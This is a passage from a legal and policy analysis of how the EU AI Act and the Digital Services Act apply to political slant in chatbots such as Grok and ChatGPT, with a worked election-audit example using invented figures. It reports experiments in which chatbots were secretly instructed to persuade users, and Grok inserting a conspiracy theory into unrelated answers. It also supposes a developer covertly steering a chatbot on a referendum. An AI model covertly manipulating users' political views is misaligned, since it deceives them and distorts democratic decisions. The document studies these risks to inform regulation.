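Courts often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The experiment answers a similar question about Grok's outputs, but not about the opinions of people who read them. It also does not show intent. The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may never have considered the subject. Its wording is not unlawful, and the researchers argue that biases like this one are currently legal in the EU.

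The posts were all from 2016, covered one topic, and included only those still available on X. The researchers ran the published instructions on one version of Grok and did not collect explanations from the live feature, which could have behaved differently. A larger audit could fix these problems. Getting the access needed to repeat the test elsewhere would be harder, because it requires both the exact instructions and a way to run the model without part of them.

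### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Experiments on conversation have produced the largest effects on opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in Science), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their agreement shifted by 9.4 percentage points in the average condition, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

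Design choices made a considerable difference:

- **Developer tuning.** A March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 release of the same model.
- **Instructions.** Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.
- **Personal information.** Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

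The extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A rule against false statements might therefore restrain the most persuasive chatbots somewhat. But falsehood itself does not appear to persuade people. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims helped.

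In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point to the quantity of information as an explanation for AI's persuasive advantage. AI models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, but their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed.

Evidence on how long these effects last is mixed. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), where a chatbot spoke for one party's supporters, the changes from a single conversation did not last.

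Warning people that an AI is politically biased can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. The correction was 28% weaker when participants first saw a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. Gallegos and colleagues had found no significant effect from labels that only identified a message as AI-written. Readers seem to care more about a source's political bias than about whether it is a machine. But the bias warning weakened corrections that were accurate, so a government or party could use such a warning to discredit a chatbot that was right.

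### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these participants had agreed to discuss a political topic with a chatbot, but most people use chatbots for tasks such as planning a trip or writing an email. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

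The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote, the estimated effects would be 1 percentage point for the hidden arguments and 21 points for the open conversation.

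The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. A chatbot that forces a topic into unrelated conversations is easy to catch, as Grok was in May 2025 when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball.

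Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. Their work is the best evidence so far against the more alarming predictions about diffuse influence. It applies less well to the dam example, because a person who asks about the dam has already raised the subject.

A smaller test in the same study is closer to that situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced view or, when instructed, a more positive one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. People who ask about a subject therefore seem considerably easier to influence than people who have to be steered towards it.

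### Why an effect on the public is so hard to prove

Even the positive chatbot was much more one-sided than the dam answers, which always give both arguments. A generous assumption is that opening with electricity instead of the farms' water moves a reader by the same 0.17 standard deviations. The update changes the order in only five answers out of 100, so the average reader would move by about 0.0085 standard deviations. To detect a difference that small, with the same significance level and power as the output audit, researchers would need more than 200,000 people in each group. Measuring everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce that number, but probably only to tens of thousands.

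The audit needs about 3,100 answers. A law that required proof of a change in public opinion would therefore be far harder to enforce than one that required proof of a change in outputs. Developers could fairly reply that an effect too small to detect in 200,000 people may not need a law. That depends on what happens when exposure continues for years and people pass on what they have read, which none of these experiments measured. The human studies followed separate individuals for at most a few months, and the network study used simulated people.

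X could run much of the missing experiment. It could remove the guideline from "Explain this post" for some communities of users and keep it for others, then survey both groups a year later. It would have to assign whole communities rather than individual users, because users who never open an explanation may still read posts by people who do. Outside researchers can copy X's instructions but cannot change what its users see.

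## 2025 and 2026: the AI Act's rules on manipulation and on the largest models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that build and run AI systems, so it could apply to a chatbot even when nobody can point to an unlawful answer. Besides the disclosure duties in Article 50, three parts of the Act concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation, Annex III covers systems meant to influence votes, and Articles 51 and 55 require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

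### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. It carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For that reason the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) recommend reading it narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

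A system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition in this table:

| Condition | How the Commission explains it | The chatbot's lean on the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system in the EU | Developers and professional users are both responsible | Met |
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | It works below people's awareness, undermines their free choice or misleads them | Doubtful, since each answer is accurate and gives both arguments |
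| The technique materially distorts behaviour | People become substantially less able to make an informed decision, and decide differently as a result | Very unlikely for any one reader |
| The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The harm is mainly physical, psychological, financial or economic | Hard to show |

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition.

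Accuracy is not a complete defence. The European Commission points to consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The guidelines also list "misdirection", drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest, as a subliminal technique. A complainant could argue that opening with the dam's electricity does this, but the argument is weak because the same answer then explains the loss of water.

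The ban also does not require intent. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final text also covers systems that have that effect. A model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters reward them. But the Commission would not apply the ban to manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate measures against significant harm. A developer whose raters happened to prefer answers about electricity could therefore argue that the ban does not apply because it took such measures.

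The standard for causation is fairly lenient. An authority has to prove only that the technique is likely to distort the decisions of an average person in the affected group, not that anyone changed their mind. It could rely on existing research and on information about how the system affects people in practice, so it would not need to run an enormous experiment on readers of the dam answers.

The small size of the effect is a much greater obstacle. In its guidelines, the European Commission excludes "minor influence". It counts scale and cumulative effects when judging whether harm is significant, but the effects on individuals must always be material. The update to the dam answers would hardly change the average reader's opinion, so it would not be enough under the guidelines, however many people read the answers.

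The types of harm the ban covers also fit political influence badly. Damage to society can add to a physical, psychological or economic harm, but under the guidelines it is not enough by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm in this sense. Farmers who lost their water would have suffered economic harm, and the ban protects people other than the system's users. But an authority would have to connect the lean to readers' votes, those votes to a government's decision, and the decision to the farmers' losses.

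The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, in which people know about the attempt to influence them and can judge the arguments. This may leave little for the ban to cover. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, the hidden arguments resembled a prohibited technique but barely changed opinions. The open conversation changed them much more and would probably have been lawful.

### Systems "intended to be used" to influence votes

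Point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, examine data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose that the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, call the system's actual effect on voters "immaterial". According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft requires a system to be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be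 incidentally capable of it".

Under the draft, a chatbot that a party uses to persuade voters would be high-risk, as would an AI application that recommends the party closest to a voter's views. An election authority's neutral chatbot about polling stations would not be. The draft also leaves out general recommender systems, although it acknowledges that they can influence political opinions in practice.

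The AI Act can exempt a tool from its high-risk category if the tool only improves work that a person has already completed. A tool that checks the tone of campaign texts and suggests new wording could therefore be exempt. By the same reasoning, an "Improve my post" button might also be exempt, even if a party offered it to its supporters. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that such edits can reverse the stance of a post.

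Tsirtsis and colleagues agree that the models and features they tested fall outside point 8(b), because influencing votes is not their stated purpose. They suggest that the Act could apply if further research established a causal link to voting. Under the Commission's draft, such proof would not bring the models and features under point 8(b), because classification depends on purpose.

Organisations regularly ask whether general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people can use them for anything, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under the European Commission's draft, the answer depends on how the provider presents the tool. If a company promotes a system as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms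 of service is not enough if the company's advertising encourages it.

A general chatbot can stay out of the category if it has "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. One example in the draft guidelines is a chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy infers that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool. It welcomes this but finds the point "somewhat buried", and asks the Commission to state it clearly in the final guidelines, due by the end of 2026.

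The safeguard would do little about the chatbot's slant on the dam. Suppose an EU country holds a referendum on a treaty about sharing the river. The chatbot declines to tell people how to vote, so it is not high-risk. When people ask what the dam does, it still opens with the upstream country's argument 55% of the time. A voter could read several of these answers just before voting without receiving any voting advice.

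Point 8(b) may also miss deliberate influence if the provider keeps it secret. A company that openly sells a persuasion chatbot to political parties would have to comply, but a developer that secretly told its general chatbot to favour the treaty would be unlikely to mention this in the instructions for users. The European Commission notes in its 2025 guidelines on the ban that a system's stated purpose usually doesn't include a manipulative objective. Article 5(1)(a) could apply to the secret instruction, but only if an authority could show a material effect on individual voters and significant harm, and a distorted referendum might not count as such harm.

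### Duties for the largest models

Whether Articles 51 and 55 apply to a model depends on what it can do, whatever its intended purpose. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and cyberattacks.

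Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the relevant part for the Commission in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it. The chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

When a company identifies systemic risks under the Code, it must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The methods are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations or where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

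Part of the definition describes the dam answers well, because they reach a large population and no reader could detect the shift. But "strategic" and "targeting" imply that somebody is pursuing a goal. The definition therefore fits a company that uses a model to run adaptive fake personas, as GoLaxy's leaked documents describe, much better than it fits a slant that began with newspaper paywalls.

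The Future of Life Institute's text also requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond these four, drawing on examples that include risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information. A developer could consider an unintended political slant among these other risks, but only after concluding that the slant was systemic.

For each risk it identifies, the company gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It might review training data for signs of tampering or survey people about the model's effects on them. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The company keeps monitoring the model after release.

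The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For harmful manipulation, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can add other measures, such as the model's propensities (how it tends to behave). For example, a company might set a tier at the ability to move opinions by a certain number of points in a short conversation, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

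Such a test measures how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade. The lean on the dam is a propensity that appears when people ask ordinary questions. A model could therefore score low on persuasion and still favour one country, and a high score would not mean that its answers are slanted. A company may also test for slant, but the Code does not clearly require it to.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code suggests filtering training data, monitoring outputs and training the model to refuse certain requests. Refusing makes sense when someone asks for 500 fake farmers who praise the dam, but it would be a poor response to a student who wants to know what the dam does. To correct the lean by retraining, the developer would have to decide how often each country's case should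 come first, and the Code gives no guidance on that.

Developers must also report serious incidents. Under the Code, an incident report gives the start and end dates as far as the company knows them, the harm, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events that led to it. These details resemble the five elements of a message rule, and a company that noticed a lean would struggle to supply most of them.

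Before releasing a model, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the principles the model should follow and its system prompt, so officials may see instructions that outsiders cannot. The Future of Life Institute's text requires companies to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the results at a high level, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information. A published finding that the risk of manipulation was acceptable would not by itself show whether the company had tested the model's ordinary political answers or only its ability to persuade on request.

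### Whether a lawful slant can be a systemic risk

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that Article 55 of the AI Act covers the biases they found. They say the Act's systemic risks include the spread at scale of disinformation or of illegal, false or discriminatory content. An AI edit that makes a post friendlier to gun control is none of these. They conclude that such biases, "while problematic", are still legal.

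They support this with Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act. They quote its references to false content, harmful bias and disinformation, but omit a relevant passage about actual or reasonably foreseeable "negative effects on democratic processes". The recital's list of risks is also not exhaustive.

A recital alone cannot create a duty, but the binding definition in Article 3(65) is also broad. It covers risks with a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on, among other things, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It does not require any output to be false or illegal. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation also covers persuasion as well as deception. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore seem to set the threshold too high by tying it to unlawful or misleading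 content. Many accurate answers could together be a systemic risk if their effect on democratic processes were large enough.

Another part of Article 3(65) better supports their conclusion. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Code's chairs call this requirement the core of the definition. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found slanted editing in several small models too, so it is not specific to the most advanced ones.

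The counterargument is that reach matters more than capability here. A small model with a strong bias may be harmless if few people use it, while a slight bias in ChatGPT reaches more than a billion people a week. The Code counts a model's reach and number of users as factors that can increase a risk, but they don't replace the link to high-impact capabilities. A developer could also argue that people would get much the same slant from an older model, so its new model creates no new risk.

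The size of the effect also matters, and a five-point change in which argument comes first probably falls below any reasonable threshold. A deliberate slant would be harder to dismiss, since Velez and colleagues' chatbot measurably shifted opinions of social media when instructed to be positive about it. If a leading developer gave similar instructions about a governing party to a chatbot with a billion users, the Commission could reasonably argue that this threatened democratic processes. It would still have to explain why the risk was specific to the most advanced models.

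The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although Tsirtsis and colleagues also describe it as "not yet in force". According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Providers of the largest models have had their duties since August 2025, with a transition period until August 2027 for models already on the market. Of the three sets of rules, only the high-risk duties have yet to start.

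Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to evaluate models could matter most for diffuse influence. Under the Act, it can test a model directly to investigate systemic risks, and request access through technical interfaces or source code. It could ask a model thousands of political questions with and without a particular instruction, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok. Unlike them, it would not have to depend on a company publishing its instructions. But it would first need reason to think that a model's political slant might be a systemic risk, or to suspect that the provider had neglected its duties. Outsiders can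 seldom provide such evidence from the answers they happen to receive.

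## 2026: the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties reach ChatGPT

Under the AI Act, the European Commission needs some grounds for suspicion before it tests a model. The Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, requires the largest online services to look for risks in their own systems every year, even if nobody has complained, and to publish a report. On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services with these duties.

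### The yearly cycle

The duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* reported the first round in April 2023, which covered 17 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. Their duties began four months later. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises the full list, of which five articles matter most here:

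| Article | What the company must do | In the dam example |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | Measure how often answers open with each country's case |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Change the search, the instructions or the model |
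| 37 | Have an independent auditor check its compliance every year | Find out whether the measurement was sound |
| 39 | Publish a repository of the advertisements it carries | Show who advertised beside the answers, but not the lean |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers studying systemic risks | Let outsiders repeat the measurement |

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

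The DSA also has rules about individual posts. For instance, a platform must let users report posts they consider illegal, and someone must then decide whether they are. Article 34 concerns how the service works. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as a shift of scrutiny from content to the systems that distribute it. If a video platform had removed every illegal video about the dam, it would still have to assess whether its recommendations favour lawful videos from one side. The Commission could fine it for a careless assessment without finding fault with any particular video.

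Companies must also consider whether anyone is deliberately manipulating their service, such as a ministry that floods the web with pages meant for chatbots to pick up. A slant in a chatbot's answers that began with newspaper paywalls would also be relevant. The company does not need to know whether anyone intended the slant before it assesses the effect.

### What the reports and audits contain

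The companies carried out their first assessments in 2023 but didn't publish them until November 2024, together with the first audits. The reports listed risks and described existing measures, such as moderation policies and reporting tools. Civil society groups complained that the reports focused on what users posted and paid too little attention to the design of the services. They also found few figures that outsiders could use to judge whether the measures worked.

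*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now considered generative AI when assessing every kind of harm, whereas a year earlier they had treated AI as an emerging threat. Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake sexual content cheaper to produce but mostly discussed content made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating X over images from its own chatbot, Grok.

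TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that nobody can tell from this how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed. A chatbot company could likewise report an equally impressive number of political answers checked for errors without revealing whether its chatbot's answers were slanted.

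The companies choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). This is a weakness, but auditors do sometimes reject their clients' reasoning. In 2026 FTI Consulting found for the second year running that Pornhub had not complied with its duty to protect minors, after the site again refused to verify every visitor's age.

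### Fines and investigations

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, against X, for €120 million. It objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, which could mislead users about whether X had verified an account, under the ban on deceptive design; to faults in X's advertisement repository, under Article 39; and to obstacles for researchers who wanted public data, under Article 40. The fine did not rest on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

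On 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. Temu had also failed to assess properly whether its recommendations helped illegal products to spread. An independent organisation bought goods from Temu for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu disagreed with the decision.

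In July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* attributes the fine to inadequate measures against prohibited, unsafe and counterfeit goods. This suggests a breach of Article 35, the duty to mitigate risks. The Commission's preliminary findings in 2025 had concerned both risk assessment and mitigation.

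The European Commission has criticised Meta's handling of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in preliminary findings (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

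The test purchases on Temu resemble an output audit because both sample what a service delivers and calculate a rate. But a tester can identify a particular dangerous charger that is already illegal to sell, while an auditor who samples answers about the dam will find none that is unlawful on its own. The fines on Temu and AliExpress show that the Commission will enforce the risk duties, but not that it would enforce them against a pattern of lawful speech.

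A case about Romania comes closer. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate whose campaign relied heavily on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the authorities released intelligence reports about a coordinated campaign on the platform. On 17 December the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under Articles 34 and 35. It is examining whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risk that someone would manipulate its recommendations during an election, and how TikTok handled paid political content. Almost two years later, the Commission does not appear to have made a final decision.

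Another action against TikTok concerns the design of its feed, as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported in November. The complaint is about a succession of videos drawing a viewer further into a subject, so it does not depend on any one video being unlawful. If it succeeds, it would be a more useful precedent for chatbots than a case about unsafe chargers.

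### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for the DSA's strictest duties. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) put the figure at 120.4 million in October 2025, when the Commission was already considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The Commission has since designated it a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service subject to those duties.

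The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months to comply, so the duties begin at about the turn of the year. The public may wait much longer for a report, because a company has to publish its assessment only after the audit. The services designated in the first round published theirs 15 months after their duties began. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first report would appear in spring 2028.

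### Whether a service that writes answers is a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns "results in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as saying that ChatGPT qualifies because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to users' questions, including by searching the web.

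Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for this result six months earlier. A chatbot looks through websites for the user and puts what it finds into an answer, and the definition does not require a list of links. The article also argues that ChatGPT counts as an intermediary because it stores users' feedback. That argument is weaker, since storing feedback is not why people use a search service.

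Joan Barata, a law professor whom Jahangir interviewed before the designation, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's categories of intermediary. He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even if the answers draw on a search. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University similarly argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that an intermediary is supposed to be essentially neutral towards other people's content and has no editorial responsibility for it, but ChatGPT writes most of what its users read.

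The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews strengthens this objection, because the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. If ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own statements, it seems odd to call OpenAI an intermediary. But the DSA's introductory paragraphs separate a service's duties of care from its liability for content. So a company could be required to assess the risks of its search service and also be liable for a false statement the service generated.

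The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, the category that includes social networks. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this might have helped OpenAI. Platforms have some protection from liability because their users supply the content, so the label would have implied that someone other than OpenAI supplies what the model writes.

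The Commission's reading seems better for answers based on a web search. The definition's wording is broad, and someone who asks ChatGPT for today's polling results is using it much as they would use Google. No EU court appears to have applied the definition to generative AI. The EU's General Court rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon to their designations as platforms, but neither company runs a search engine. Peers reports that both have appealed.

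### Conversations without a web search

ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. According to Stan, the DSA should now cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. If it doesn't, the law would exclude some of the conversations in which a slant matters most.

Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine of AWO, a Brussels consultancy, say they think the chat function could qualify as a related system.

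The argument is plausible because the same model can write both search and chat answers in the same window, and ChatGPT may automatically choose whether to search. If the chat function were exempt, a voter could ask two questions in a row without knowing that the DSA applied to only one of the answers. OpenAI could also reduce the number of answers the DSA covers by having ChatGPT search less often.

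The Commission's earlier practice supports both a broad and a narrow reading of ChatGPT's designation. In 2025 it told Jahangir that a language model could come under the DSA if a company integrated it into a designated service. On that view, X's duties should already extend to "Explain this post", the Grok feature whose instructions Tsirtsis and colleagues tested. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service, so a designation need not cover everything a company offers under one name. The decision on ChatGPT does not appear to distinguish between its functions, and Il Sole 24 Ore also treats the designation's scope as an open question.

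Even a narrow reading would cover some causes of slant in ordinary chat, because an assessment of search-based answers has to consider the model that wrote them. If training or tuning has made the model favour the upstream country, the slant will probably appear with search on or off. The narrow reading would miss a slant that appears only when ChatGPT relies on its training data, for example when it answers a question about an old dispute without searching.

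### Whether a lawful slant is a systemic risk under the DSA

Vermeulen and Lemoine believe Article 34 lets regulators examine ChatGPT quite broadly, "from training data to output ranking". They also consider how it selects, ranks and cites sources, because one of the DSA's introductory paragraphs identifies algorithmic amplification as a cause of systemic risk. They expect this to matter most for risks such as harm to elections and public debate.

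Tsirtsis and colleagues are more doubtful. They accept that AI edits which shift people's posts could harm freedom of expression, public debate and voting, but say researchers have yet to establish the causal link. They also think biased outputs do not violate human rights or count as misinformation or disinformation, which must be false or misleading. They conclude that judges might not regard the edits as a systemic risk.

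The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Vermeulen and Lemoine mainly discuss what a company has to examine, while Tsirtsis and colleagues ask whether the law would prevent the harm. A company can hardly know whether a slant is serious before measuring it.

The text of Article 34 favours the broader view of the legal threshold. It lists illegal content as one category of systemic risk. Another is any actual or foreseeable negative effect on "civic discourse and electoral processes", which would add little if it also required illegal content. The word "foreseeable" means that a company cannot wait for proof that votes have changed. Under the DSA's introductory paragraphs, companies should also consider lawful information that contributes to systemic risks, but these paragraphs single out misleading and deceptive content, which gives Tsirtsis and colleagues' reading some support.

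Article 34(1)(b) offers a further route because it covers negative effects on fundamental rights, expressly including the freedom and pluralism of the media. Suppose ChatGPT's answers about the dam usually link to the upstream country's state news agency, which is free to read, and seldom to the downstream country's paywalled newspapers. The concern is that people see too narrow a range of sources, even if the articles are accurate. Newspapers also lose readers. Verfassungsblog cites research by the company TollBit reporting that people click through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search.

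This route is useful because citations are easy to count, but it covers only part of the problem. ChatGPT could cite a wide range of newspapers and still open with the upstream country's argument. OpenAI could also reasonably say that it cannot cite newspapers that block its crawlers.

The DSA is more suitable than the AI Act in one respect, because a systemic risk under the DSA does not have to be specific to the most advanced models. Its duties apply to ChatGPT because of how many people use it. The two laws overlap, so the AI Act's introductory paragraphs presume that a model inside a designated service meets the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover.

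The size of the effect is still a problem, as it is under the AI Act. Companies must consider how severe and probable a risk is, so the small lean on the dam would probably not count, but a larger slant during an election might.

### A worked example: election answers

Suppose the downstream country belongs to the EU and is about to elect a parliament. The government wants to sign a treaty that accepts the dam, and the opposition wants to reject the treaty. OpenAI has to decide whether ChatGPT's answers pose a systemic risk. The figures below are invented.

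**What to measure.** OpenAI first needs realistic questions, which it can draw from its own records. It prepares 600 questions from voters who say they lean towards the government and 600 matching questions from voters who lean towards the opposition. It then classifies each answer by whether it mainly supports the treaty, opposes it or does neither. Tsirtsis and colleagues' measure of support bias, which they used on Grok, suits this test:

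support bias = share of government-leaning voters whose answer supports the treaty − share of opposition-leaning voters whose answer opposes it

If the shares are 45% and 33%, the support bias is 12 percentage points. With 600 answers in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Tsirtsis and colleagues also measured opposition bias, which compares how often answers contradict people on each side. OpenAI should report both measures, because a chatbot could agree with both sides equally often but contradict only one.

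**Where it comes from.** OpenAI can repeat the test with one thing changed at a time:

| Version of ChatGPT | Support bias |
|---|---|
| Normal, with web search | 12 points |
| Web search off | 2 points |
| Web search on, with an equal number of pages from each side | 3 points |
| Web search on, without the system prompt's advice on style | 11 points |

These results would suggest that the choice of web pages causes most of the bias. The one-point difference in the last row is well within the margin of error. OpenAI would also count how often the answers cite each site, as evidence about media pluralism.

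If 200,000 voters asked such questions, half from each side, about 45,000 government supporters and 33,000 opposition supporters would get an answer that backed their view. These figures measure the bias's reach. To estimate how many people would change their vote, OpenAI would have to rely on experiments such as those by Velez and colleagues, which give only rough guidance. The seriousness of the risk would also depend on how close the election was.

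The auditor could check the results by rerunning a sample of the questions and having people classify some of the answers again. The Commission can demand data and ask OpenAI to explain how its algorithms work, and Ireland's media regulator shares some of the supervision. The fine on Temu indicates that a report would be unacceptable if it discussed chatbots and elections in general without testing ChatGPT itself.

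Outside researchers have two ways to get data. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism. Under Article 40(12), other qualifying researchers have a right to the service's publicly accessible data. This helps less with a chatbot than with a social network, because most conversations are private. Researchers can question ChatGPT themselves, but they need internal records to see what voters ask it.

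The scope of Article 40 is unclear. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, asked in Jahangir's article whether Article 40 might cover training data or even a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) if researchers need them to identify a systemic risk. OpenAI would probably object that these are trade secrets.

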